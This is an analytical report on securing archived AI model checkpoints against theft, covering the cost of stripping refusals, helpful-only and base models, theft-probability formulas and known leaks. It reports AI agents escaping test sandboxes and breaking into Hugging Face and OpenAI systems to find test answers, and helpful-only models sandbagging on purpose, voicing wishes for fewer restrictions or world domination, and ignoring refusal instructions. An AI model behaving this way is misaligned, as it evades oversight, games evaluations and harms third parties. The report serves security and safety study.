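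Kimi K2's refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7% on the company's own tests but only from 88% to 51% on established public tests, so the apparent success of a removal depends a good deal on who chose the requests. Many refusals on other topics survived, as intended. On the public tests, the edited model still refused 88% of requests about chemical and biological topics. Hadetskyi and colleagues report that publicly available "uncensored" versions of Kimi K2, which were edited less selectively, refuse between 0% and 20% of requests in every domain.

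Some models, including GLM 4.7 and Mistral-Large, barely changed. Across all 24 models, refusals of requests about cybercrime fell by an average of only 15.5 percentage points, partly because a few models had refused little to begin with. A model's size did not predict how easily it lost its refusals, but its type of safety training and architecture were better predictors. These results are the best available evidence that refusal training can survive theft, but they come from applying one fixed procedure to every model. A thief needs to succeed with only one model and can adjust the procedure or switch to further training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, and that a developer can at best make the job tedious.

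Further training remains cheap at this size. Researchers who evaluated Kimi K2.5 in April 2026 needed less than $500 of computing for their fine-tuning result, according to Nexairi Mentis' web article *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* In the rating sheet above, post-training a finished base model cost $560 million. Even if removing a frontier model's refusals cost $50,000, a hundred times the $500, that would be less than 0.01% of the cost of post-training.

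Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, wrote in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) that people have removed the guardrails from large open-weight systems within days of their release. His organisation assessed nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models in a test of terrorist misuse. Two of the models were versions with the guardrails removed that anyone could download, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

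All of this evidence comes from open-weight models, and a closed developer's archived models may have had stronger safety training. The developer can check this on its own models by trying to remove the refusals from its released model and recording the cost, how often the model still refuses and how much quality it loses. Hadley knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published such a test. A reviewer should ask for one when a developer says that its safety-trained checkpoints need less protection than its helpful-only ones.

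### What removal does to the model's abilities

Removing refusal behavior might reduce a stolen model's quality. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3's MMLU score fell by 0.028, the largest drop, and no other model's score changed by more than 0.006. But multiple-choice tests can miss damage. Dombrowski and colleagues asked the Llama 3 models harmless trivia questions and had another model grade the written answers. Most of the versions altered by further training scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals, although their multiple-choice scores had held up. The loss was smaller in larger models, and models with directly edited weights showed almost none.

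The trivia test uses short questions, so it does not show how well a stripped model would do at long tasks such as breaking into a network over several hours, where a small loss of reliability at each step would add up. Hadley thinks that removal at frontier scale is uncertain and often does some damage. If Hadley is right, a helpful-only model from the developer might be noticeably better than anything a thief could make from the released version. This is the main reason the extra danger could be larger than the price of removal suggests.

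Removing refusals also can't give a model abilities that it lacks. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold for biological risk. A checkpoint's underlying capability therefore matters more than its refusals, so losing a weak helpful-only model is less dangerous than losing a strong safety-trained one.

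An outside thief who can break into a well-defended archive and run a trillion-weight model almost certainly has the engineer and the few hundred dollars needed to remove refusal training. By stealing a model without that training, the thief saves a few days of work and may avoid some loss of quality. A developer should therefore protect the safety-trained weights of its best model about as strongly as the helpful-only version.

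### Base models

Base models have had no refusal training either, but people have sometimes treated their failure to follow instructions reliably as a safeguard. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*. They gave five base models, without further training, 240 harmful questions, 30 in each of eight categories. They asked each question first on its own and then after a few worked examples. For comparison, they trained the chat version of each model to comply with harmful requests.

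GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on relevance, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and detail. These are the averages:

| Model | Base model, question alone | Base model, with examples | Chat version, maliciously fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.05 | 4.30 | 3.93 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.83 | 4.15 | 3.75 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.13 | 4.20 | 3.70 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 2.24 | 3.80 | 3.54 |
| InternLM 7B | 2.59 | 3.99 | 2.96 |

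When given examples, every base model did better than its maliciously fine-tuned counterpart. A thief with one of these base models could have gotten usable answers without training it or having much skill.

The averages are a crude measure of danger, though, because an answer can score well for clarity and accuracy without helping the person who asked. Wang and colleagues also tried an existing method that uses examples to make a base model act as a well-behaved assistant. With it, Llama 2 70B averaged 3.29, higher than its score for the question alone. Yet it got only 1.22 for relevance, which measures how well an answer fulfils the harmful request. Looking at relevance and detail separately is safer. With Wang and colleagues' own examples, Llama 2 70B scored 4.22 and 3.30 on these, against 3.14 and 2.28 for the fine-tuned chat version, so their conclusion holds. However, their judge was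 a language model, and an expert might have found many of the detailed answers wrong.

Newer base models may learn to refuse harmful requests without refusal training. In 2026, researchers in two AI safety fellowship programmes, MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, briefly instruction-tuned several open base models on harmless mathematics problems. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects too, but some of them also refused many harmful requests. A likely reason is that recent pretraining text includes many conversations in which chatbots refuse requests, so a model that learns to act like an assistant also learns to refuse. Llama 2 dates from 2023, when there was much less of this text.

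These refusals are only a small obstacle. In *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models*, Ko, Yang and colleagues (2025) used public data to turn an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model into a helpful-only one. Its refusal rate was 71.59% lower than a conventionally trained model's, and its general abilities were as good. A thief could do the same with a stolen base model, though the resulting model would still refuse some requests.

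Lermen and colleagues compared a Llama 2 chat model, whose safety training they had removed, with unrestricted assistants that others had built from the Llama 2 base model using training examples without refusals. The assistants built from the base model answered most harmful requests but refused slightly more often than the modified chat model. Starting from a model without refusal training therefore gave no advantage. Today it would usually be a disadvantage, because the base model also lacks everything that reinforcement learning adds. Sorting an archive by whether models have had refusal training would give the base model stronger protection, when the chat model needs it more.

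### How helpful-only models behave

The comparison so far has assumed that a helpful-only model does whatever anyone asks. The fellowship researchers tested five existing models and found that this is only roughly true. Three were helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two were Jinx, a public helpful-only version of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, and another Qwen model whose refusals someone had removed by editing the weights.

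The helpful-only version of Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful requests, and that of Opus 4.5 sometimes did. Anthropic had the same problem with the helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 also underperformed on purpose more often than the ordinary version in a test of simple arithmetic, which it took after reading that a high score would interfere with a goal it had been given. Refusals or deliberate underperformance could make a model's dangerous capabilities look weaker than they are, so a developer that uses such a model to measure them should check for both before relying on the result.

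Jinx, the edited Qwen model and Sonnet 4 also showed some misalignment, meaning that they expressed aims or gave advice that nobody had trained them to give. Jinx was by far the worst. It suggested crimes to users who had not asked about any, and it expressed a wish for world domination. Sonnet 4 showed misalignment far less often, usually by expressing a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. Even that would be a bad trait in a capable model with access to the developer's own systems. Most of the five models also agreed with users who described obvious delusions.

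When the researchers gave these helpful-only models a system prompt (standing instructions that apply to a whole conversation) asking them to refuse harmful requests, the models generally kept helping with such requests, even though they could follow other system prompts. An engineer who wants to use a helpful-only model for a routine internal job therefore can't make it safe through the system prompt. The protection has to come from software outside the model and from limits on who can use it.

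Simple training for compliance often produces these faults. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models on examples of compliance with harmful requests, and saw many of the same problems. Control models trained on harmless examples did not become badly misaligned. Most of the faults shrank when the researchers added training that described a consistent, well-behaved character for a helpful-only model. However, the models still tended to validate delusions, and some versions underperformed on purpose more often. A developer can therefore make better helpful-only models than most of those tested, but it has to work on each fault and test for it.

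Further changes to a helpful-only model can also bring out faults that were barely visible before. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that a helpful-only version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 7% of the time in tests, and that training it on some sets of harmless human-written data raised the rate to as much as three times that level. The paper does not establish whether other models behave the same way. Still, archive operators should retest each new variant of a helpful-only model as if it were a new model, even if the extra training looked innocent.

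The helpful-only model is a little less attractive to a thief because it may need the same treatment as the safety-trained one to remove its last refusals, and because it may encourage a bad plan that a better assistant would have questioned. An expert would notice most of the errors, but an amateur might not. This makes the model less useful to an amateur for a complicated attack, but it doesn't protect anyone the amateur wants to hurt.

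### Insiders and public leaks

Removing a model's refusals cheaply requires access to its weights. An employee or outside tester who can only send requests to a running model can't edit it, and has to find wording that gets past its refusals. The difficulty varies greatly between models. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four hosted models. It got that help from Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but not from Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

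Hosted models usually have filters and monitoring in addition to refusal training, so an insider using an unfiltered internal copy should have an easier time than an outside attacker. In Hadley's test, which allowed one attempt per request and no tricks, safety-trained models complied with 17% of requests when the requester stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the same person claimed to be a researcher. An employee of an AI company can make that claim convincingly. Most of the models were open-weight and some were small, so the figures for a frontier model could be much lower. Even so, a safety-trained model would have refused a good part of the insider's requests, while the stripped models in the same test complied with nearly everything.

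Missing refusal training makes a large difference for insiders, so helpful-only models need their own rules of use. A developer can also reduce the risk by giving safety-trained versions to staff whose work doesn't require a helpful-only model.

The other people who can't easily remove refusals are unskilled recipients of a leaked model. If the leak is a helpful-only model, anyone able to run it can misuse it immediately, whereas with a safety-trained model they have to wait for someone else to remove the refusals and share the result. Judging by open-weight releases, that would take days. Casper and colleagues counted thousands of public text models that people had fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and Hadley notes that versions with the refusals removed circulate on the same websites as the originals.

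A few days can be useful, because the developer could warn governments and ask websites to take the files down, but how useful depends on the model's size. A small model runs on a home computer, so unskilled people could use a leaked helpful-only version at once. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and is far too large to run on one. Most people could use a leaked model of that size only if somebody with a computing cluster offered it as a service, and that operator could also remove the refusals. Missing refusal training therefore adds least to the danger of a public leak for the largest models. It could add more if the model were handed over privately, for example by a thief to a small extremist group that can rent chips but has no one who understands model training. Such a group might never manage to remove the refusals, or might be too cautious to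 ask for help.

### Models protected by what they don't know

Refusal training discourages a model from sharing dangerous knowledge but does not remove it. Some developers also try to keep that knowledge out of the model, either by filtering it from the pretraining text or by unlearning, which is further training meant to remove something the model has already learned. If either method works, a thief who strips the refusals gets little dangerous knowledge from the model. One checkpoint can then be much more dangerous than another.

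The most informative filtering experiment is by O'Brien and colleagues (2025), who pretrained several models of 6.9 billion weights after removing text related to biological threats. They then attacked the models by training them on such text. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as existing safeguards added after pretraining could withstand, and filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, estimate that the filtering used less than 1% of the computing for the training run. However, the filtering also removed many harmless documents, and a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it in the request or gives the model a search tool.

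This is a real barrier compared with the few hundred dollars it takes to remove refusals. A thief would have to collect a large body of specialised text and know which text mattered. But a model of 6.9 billion weights is less than a hundredth the size of a frontier model, and a larger model might infer some of the missing material from related science. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works best when the developer removes a whole field of science or engineering, and works poorly for narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. One filter was ineffective when OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss. It is also unclear whether filtering can help with hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

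How much filtering reduces the danger of an archive depends on when the developer applied it. If the developer filtered the data from the start of pretraining, every checkpoint in the run lacks the knowledge, including the base model and any helpful-only version made from it. Those checkpoints are less dangerous than their missing refusal training would suggest. A checkpoint from another run that used unfiltered text is more of a concern. The developer might have trained one as a comparison, to measure the filter's effect, or might still have the previous generation of the model. A thief who took that checkpoint wouldn't need to teach the filtered model what it had missed.

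A training run that uses unlearning always includes a dangerous checkpoint, because the one from just before the unlearning still has the knowledge, along with nearly all the finished model's other abilities. Unlearning is also a weaker safeguard, since Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which further training brought the removed abilities back. A thief who has the older checkpoint doesn't need to do that training and avoids any damage the unlearning did. Protecting this checkpoint less than the final model would defeat the purpose of the unlearning.

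The difference is greatest for a developer that gives its finished weights away. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), and planned to publish the weights. Once it publishes them, nobody has a reason to steal the finished model, and its refusals offer very little protection because anyone can try to remove them. If Moonshot made the reduction late in training, its archive also contains a version of nearly the same model with the hacking ability intact. That checkpoint would need the strongest protection in the archive, whether or not it had received refusal training. The archive's records should therefore show, for each checkpoint, which data filters applied to its training run and whether it was saved before or after any unlearning or similar reduction.

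## How extra copies change the chance of theft

A thief needs only one copy of a checkpoint, so each additional place where the developer keeps it gives the thief another chance. The chance of theft depends much more on how many separate systems, keys and people could give a thief access than on the number of files. If 200 checkpoints are in one storage system and the same keys open them all, they share the same defences and a single break-in exposes them all, so theft is not 200 times as likely as it would be with one checkpoint.

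### Counting locations instead of files

Suppose that *m* locations hold a checkpoint, that thieves have the same chance *p* of robbing each location in any year, and that a robbery at one has no connection with a robbery at another. Each location gets through a year safely with probability 1 − *p*. Over *t* years the checkpoint stays safe only if this happens all *mt* times, so the chance of at least one theft is

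*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐᵗ

If the chance of theft at each location, *p*, is 1% a year, the chance of at least one theft over five years is 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% with one location and 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.2% with four. The 1% is only for illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure. One backup in a second location nearly doubles the five-year risk, from 4.9% to 9.6%, so each backup needs a good reason, such as protection against a fire.

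The number of files does not appear in the formula. These are the five-year chances for four ways of arranging an archive:

| Arrangement | Files stored | Chance that a thief gets something | Chance that a thief gets the most dangerous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint in one location | 1 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 200 checkpoints in one location | 200 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 200 checkpoints divided among four locations | 200 | 18.2% | 4.9% |
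| 200 checkpoints, all copied to four locations | 800 | 18.2% | 18.2% |

Dividing the archive makes it more likely that some files will be stolen, but it limits each thief to 50 files. It can also keep related checkpoints apart, which makes it harder for a thief to average them or compare them for weaknesses. Copying the whole archive to every location provides neither protection.

In practice the second row should be slightly worse than the first. A large archive is a more tempting target, and more employees have a reason to open it, so *p* may rise. A successful thief also gets far more. Deleting checkpoints from a location therefore reduces what a thief can take much more than it reduces the chance of theft.

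Real locations are not equally secure. If each has its own annual chance, the formula becomes

*P* = 1 − [(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₘ)]ᵗ

If three well-defended locations each have a 0.1% chance of theft a year, the chance of at least one theft over five years is 1.5%. Adding one research server with a 5% annual chance raises the total to 23.8%, and better security at the first three locations could not lower it much. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, lead author on RAND's study, described security as roughly a weakest-link game for this reason.

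### Shared credentials and trusted people

The formula assumes that thefts are independent, which is false when one password, key or administrator account opens several locations. Suppose an archive has a 0.1% annual chance of theft and three research servers have 3% each. With separate credentials, the archive's risk over five years is 0.5%. If all four systems store the login details of an administrator who can open any of them, a thief who breaks into one research server can also open the archive, and the archive's five-year risk rises to 37%. The chance of a break-in to at least one of the four systems is 37% in both cases, but shared credentials let a thief who breaks into any of them also take the most dangerous checkpoints, which are in the archive.

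Some shared credentials are easy to overlook. Experts told RAND that even in systems with several layers of defence, a few people in technical operations or the legal department may have emergency access to all the encryption keys. Two archives with different passwords still share a weakness if the same emergency account opens both. Storage sites can also share a supplier. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers hid a backdoor in one company's software updates, and 18,000 organisations installed it. Two sites that install the same compromised update can both be breached at the same time.

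Shared weaknesses can also make the formula overstate the risk. If the only realistic attack would open all four locations at once, theft is no more likely with four copies than with one, and the five-year chance is 4.9% instead of 18.2%. Most developers will be somewhere in between, with some risks common to all locations and others specific to each.

Each person who can read the full weights adds to the risk of theft, much as each storage location does. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo imagined a chief executive who is 98% confident in each of 50 employees. If all 50 can copy the weights, the chance that at least one of them leaks the file is nearly two-thirds. With ten such employees, it would be 18%. Nevo doubted that anyone could be that sure of 50 people, given that the weights are worth hundreds of millions of dollars and someone might bribe or blackmail an employee.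 The percentages are invented, but the risk rises with the number of people who have access, so a reviewer who hears that a developer has only one archive should ask how many accounts can read from it.

### Comparing the archive with copies that serve customers

A released model's weights are already on many servers. RAND considered five environments where a developer has to protect them: training, research, internal use, the service that answers customers, and installations that other organisations run for themselves. An archive adds to these, so how much it raises the chance of theft depends on how exposed the others are.

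If ten separate locations serve customers and each has a 1% annual chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft over five years is 39.5% without an archive. Adding an archive with the same security raises it to 42.5%. An offline archive with a 0.1% annual chance of theft raises it only to 39.8%.

A well-run archive is likely to be safer than a serving location. Customers need constant access to a serving location, which limits how far the developer can isolate its servers. Those servers also use specialised chips and machine-learning software. Nevo called this kind of software "shockingly insecure", partly because companies have rushed it to market and it depends on so much other code. An archive can stay disconnected most of the time and needs only simple storage software, but it still isn't perfectly safe. One expert told RAND that classified networks meant to be cut off from the internet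 had about 300 unintended communication events a year, and RAND cites 17 families of malware that used USB devices to breach disconnected networks over 15 years.

The comparison works only if the serving copies are about as useful to the thief as the archived one. This is usually true when the archive holds a helpful-only version of the current public model, because an outside thief can easily remove the public model's refusals. An offline copy of that version therefore adds little to the danger from outsiders. But no customer-facing server holds the checkpoint from before unlearning, or a stronger model that the developer decided not to release. For those files, an archive with a 1% chance of theft each year raises the combined risk from the public servers and the archive from zero to 4.9% over five years. The archive may also hold the last copies of a retired model. A retired model is less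 valuable to a competitor, but Nevo pointed out that a model that can be used to do something terrible remains dangerous after its developer has built a better one.

An offline archive is also less isolated if researchers keep copying files out of it. An audit like the one of o3 needs working copies of the old checkpoints on machines with fast chips. The formula counts location-years, so the risk grows the longer these copies stay there. On a research server with a 5% annual chance of theft, a checkpoint adds a risk of about 0.4% if the researchers delete it after a month, and 22.6% if they forget to delete it for five years.

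### Copies that nobody watches

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and sorted them into nine categories. An extra copy helps an attacker more in some of them than in others:

| Category of attack | Example | What an extra copy adds |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting a flaw in out-of-date software | More software to keep up to date |
| Compromising existing credentials | Tricking an employee into giving up a password | More accounts that can read the weights |
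| Undermining the access control system | Forging the digital tokens that identify users | Little, if all locations use the same system |
| Bypassing the main security system | Finding a backup that nobody monitors | The opening itself |
| AI-specific attacks | Attacking the software that runs the model | Little, if nobody runs the copy |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Carrying malware into an offline system | Another network to isolate |
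| Unauthorised physical access | Breaking into a data centre | Another building to guard |
| Supply chain attacks | Tampering with a supplier's software | More suppliers, unless the locations share them |
| Human intelligence | Bribing or blackmailing staff | More people with access |

The fourth category is the most relevant to archives. It includes additional copies that the security team doesn't know about or hasn't properly secured. RAND's examples are training checkpoints left over after a run and copies that a researcher meant to keep only for a short time. These copies can exist without anyone making a bad decision, because training software saves files automatically and an engineer who moves a run to a new cluster may leave the old files behind.

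People have often stolen or accidentally exposed such copies of other kinds of data. Attackers took Uber's user records from backups in a less secure environment than the main database. A thief stole a laptop onto which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee had copied records about 17.5 million people. Several companies have thrown away hard drives without properly destroying the data on them. A 2 TB frontier checkpoint is larger than most of these files but still fits on one portable drive.

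AI developers have had the same habits. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a task force on protecting AI against the strongest states, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this was becoming less common. Thiergart personally estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some well below that. Practices may have improved since May 2025, but an archive operator can't assume they have without searching the company's own machines.

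From SL2 upwards, RAND advises developers to centralise all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access, keep weights off local devices, and track copies across the company's network. RAND calls centralisation a prerequisite for many other protections, since a developer can't log or restrict access to copies it doesn't know about.

The formula suggests that centralising is usually still the better choice, even though it puts everything in one place for a thief to take. If four copies each have a 1% annual risk of theft, their combined annual risk is 3.9%, so a single central location would be worse only if its own risk were almost four times that of each separate copy. The case for centralising is weaker when the central system is new or poorly run, or when centralising gives hundreds of people access to files that only a few could reach before.

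### Leaks and exposures

The two best-known leaks of capable models had little to do with break-ins. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to almost anyone who asked, and someone published them online. According to Nevo's account in Rodriguez and Harris, Meta planned to make the model public anyway and wasn't trying to secure it. The leak shows how quickly the risk grows with the number of people who hold a file, even if each of them is reliable. If a developer gives a file to 1,000 people and each has a 99.9% chance of keeping it private, the chance that at least one publishes it is 63%. Stricter limits on who received the Llama weights would have prevented the leak, but also defeated Meta's purpose in sharing them with researchers.

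Miqu, an older model from the French developer Mistral, leaked in early 2024. It was similar to Mistral Medium, which the company sold access to, and more capable than the models it gave away. An employee of a customer with early access anonymously uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Mistral's chief executive called the employee "overenthusiastic" and said the company had distributed the model quite openly. Even perfect security for Mistral's own archive would not have prevented the leak, because the leaked copy was on someone else's computers. Mistral could have avoided this by letting customers use the model without giving them the file.

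Neither case is much evidence of how well a developer's archive would withstand a serious attack, since both companies had been distributing the weights. In a closer parallel, Microsoft accidentally made 38 TB of confidential data public in 2023, including backups of employees' workstation disks with passwords, keys and over 30,000 internal messages. RAND attributes the exposure to an access token for Microsoft's Azure cloud storage. Such a token lets anyone who has it open certain files, and this one covered far more data than intended.

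At 2 TB per checkpoint, 38 TB is enough to store 19 models with a trillion weights each. The exposure shows that a mistake in one set of permissions can open a collection of that size without anyone breaking through the main defences. The backups also contained keys to other systems. An archive operator who checks only for stray copies of weights could therefore miss an old disk image that contains no weights but does contain a password to the archive. However, the exposure does not prove that anyone copied the files, so the case should not count as a known theft of 38 TB.

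### The break-ins of July 2026

The most serious recent case began inside OpenAI, which was testing the hacking skills of its models in July 2026 with their usual safeguards reduced. The models ran as agents, so they could use tools and carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. They were supposed to stay in isolated environments, but many got out by exploiting flaws in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test.

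Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took private test files, including one of 731 MB. A trillion-weight checkpoint is more than 2,000 times the size of that file, so the theft does not show that they could have moved a frontier model unnoticed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models.

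On July 19, agents broke further into OpenAI's own research systems. They gained full administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, stored in a cloud service. The secrets included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the events did not affect customer data or the company's products. OpenAI does not report that the agents copied any model weights, but neither of these accounts expressly rules it out. The agents were after test answers, which makes it less likely that they took weights, but a human intruder with the same access might have looked for them.

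A forgotten copy of a key can be as useful to an intruder as a forgotten copy of the weights. Shared and leftover credentials helped the agents several times. Many research workloads used the same Artifactory login, and in June agents exploited a flaw to turn it into administrator access. OpenAI removed the shared login in early July, but agents found new flaws and stole a key that Artifactory used to sign its access tokens. On July 19, agents in a separate test found the key material that others had left in a part of Artifactory anyone could read, and used it to gain administrator access again.

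OpenAI's response shows how hard it is to find every checkpoint quickly. The company reported that it had locked down the weights of the main model's family by July 23. Six days later it identified and shut down another, little-used checkpoint from that family. It then moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original research locations. OpenAI (2026) had also said in an update to its first public notice that it had encrypted the main model and restricted researchers' access to it. The company could have done much of this in advance if it had kept these files in one place, with a complete list of them.

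Because of this case, the operator should also count a testing cluster as a location in the formula if it can reach the archive or any system that stores the archive's credentials, even if the cluster holds no archived files. AI agents under test start inside the developer's network, which an outside thief has to work to reach, and thousands of them can look for a way out at once. The cluster's *p* may also rise with each new generation of models. OpenAI expects human attackers to use similar groups of agents, which would raise *p* at every other location too.

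### What public silence can show

Known leaks are a poor sample of thefts. When Rodriguez and Harris published their interview in August 2024, Nevo knew of only two leaks of capable models, Llama and Miqu, and both became known because someone posted the weights online. A spy agency or a competitor would have good reason to keep a stolen model to itself, and the developer might not notice the theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

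Attacks by the best-resourced groups are the hardest to detect. RAND says that most persistent intrusions by capable groups go on for years before anyone discovers them, and national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. The SolarWinds hackers spent about 14 months inside their targets' networks before anyone caught them. Companies also don't always report breaches to the authorities. CryptoSlate, citing the New York Times, described an intruder who read OpenAI's internal messages and stole details of its technology, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. OpenAI did not report the breach to the FBI.

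Public investigations of the July break-ins have limits. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that Hugging Face's finding of no bulk database extraction covers only the nodes it examined. That finding doesn't rule out extraction elsewhere. The research groups METR and Redwood Research conducted an outside review of the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore doesn't cover the July 19 break-in to OpenAI's research cluster. OpenAI did have the security company CrowdStrike check key findings of its own investigation.

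The absence of reported thefts is stronger evidence against some kinds of theft than others. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that someone has stolen a developer's weights. If 90% of such thefts would have become public by now, the absence of reports lowers the estimate to about 2%. If only 10% would have, the estimate falls only to about 18%. The absence of reports is therefore good evidence that nobody has posted a famous model online, but very weak evidence that no state has stolen one.

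Even if it were certain that ten developers had each gone three years without a theft, that record would not establish that the annual risk is as low as 1%. At the usual 95% confidence level, it would be statistically compatible with an annual risk of up to 9.5% per developer. The formula is more reliable for comparing two ways of storing the same checkpoints than for predicting whether they will be stolen.

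## Deciding which checkpoints to keep and for how long

A checkpoint's capability should mainly determine how well a developer protects it, and only sometimes whether the developer keeps it. Most early checkpoints are very similar to their neighbours, so deleting many of them loses little. Deleting late ones is harder to justify, because if a developer deletes 19 of 20 near-final checkpoints, auditors lose most of the evidence of how the model came to behave as it does, and a thief can still steal the remaining one.

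### Ways to run an archive

The simplest policy is to keep all checkpoints under one strict standard. This removes the need to rate them, and with it the risk of rating one too low. But people who study early pretraining then need accounts on the same system as the most dangerous files, and each extra account adds to the risk of a leak. Separate permissions for each file would reduce that risk. A strict system is also slow to use, which may tempt researchers to keep copies elsewhere.

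A developer can instead keep every checkpoint but protect the more capable ones more heavily, storing only the most capable in the most secure system. Fewer people then need access to that system. However, if the developer underrates a checkpoint's capability, a dangerous model can end up on a poorly defended server.

Another policy is to delete most of the dangerous checkpoints (the near-final and helpful-only ones) and keep the weaker ones. The most drastic policy is to delete all the weights and keep only hashes, test results and the recipe (the code, settings and training data). A hash is a short number that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash.

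For most developers, the best choice is graded protection combined with some thinning of the early checkpoints.

### Why auditors want the most dangerous files

Late checkpoints are often the most useful for auditing and the most dangerous if stolen. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes checkpoint access as a way for evaluators to examine how a model's capabilities and behaviour change during training. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) lists checkpoints and base models among the evidence that criminal investigators should look for when a case involves an AI system. The changes that interest evaluators and investigators tend to happen after pretraining, when the model is already capable. In the o3 audit, even the earliest checkpoint came from reinforcement learning.

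Keeping closely spaced checkpoints also matters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, which can make a model misaligned in unrelated conversations, and saved a checkpoint every 5 steps over 40 steps. On average, the models had completed 93% of their learning on the task before the wider misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the performance on the task. The first and last checkpoints alone could not have shown this. These were very short runs, so the step numbers mean little for a frontier model. But a model's behaviour can evidently change after its scores have nearly levelled off, so level scores are a poor reason to delete intermediate checkpoints.

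Once a developer has to keep one near-final checkpoint, keeping 19 other late checkpoints in the same place adds little to the danger, because a thief who has the first gains little from the rest. The main exception is that related checkpoints can help a thief find weaknesses in the released model's defences, but that attack usually worked with only two files. The extra checkpoints are much more useful to an auditor, who learns far more from 20 than from one.

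### Thinning a vault and emptying weaker systems

Deleting some of the near-final checkpoints in a vault hardly changes the chance of theft, because a single break-in exposes the rest. A smaller archive might attract fewer thieves and need fewer staff, but even if this lowered the annual chance of theft from 0.1% to 0.08%, the five-year chance would fall only from 0.5% to 0.4%.

Suppose that three research servers, each with a 3% annual chance of theft, also hold near-final checkpoints. The chance that a thief gets one within five years is then 37%. Moving all these files into the vault lowers that chance to 0.5%, but if the developer overlooks a single near-final checkpoint on one server, it is still 14.6%. Finding and moving stray files is therefore a much better use of an operator's time than deciding which files in the vault to delete.

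Deletion reduces the danger when it removes the last copy of a dangerous model. This matters most for unreleased models, because the developer's internal copies are the only ones that can be stolen. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release Astra 6.1 because the model failed to meet safety standards in internal testing, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

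Destroying every copy of a model that failed its safety tests prevents theft, but it also prevents anyone from finding out why the model failed. A reasonable compromise is to keep one copy in the most secure storage available, delete the others, and set a date by which investigators must either finish or justify keeping it longer.

### Keeping only hashes, test results and the recipe

A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so the hashes of 200 checkpoints of a trillion-weight model take up 6,400 bytes, while the weights take up 400 TB. An auditor can use a hash to check that a file is the original, but nobody can recreate the file from it, so hashes are useless to a thief who wants to run the model.

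*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips record hashes of the weights in their memory during training, as evidence that developers are following rules on AI training. More frequent snapshots slow the run down, so the chips would take them only often enough to catch any large run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers storing either a short hash on the chip or the full weights elsewhere. Inspectors could also re-run segments of the training to check whether they lead to the claimed result. Hashes alone are not enough for this, because inspectors need the weights from the start of each segment and, for a close match, the optimizer's stored values.

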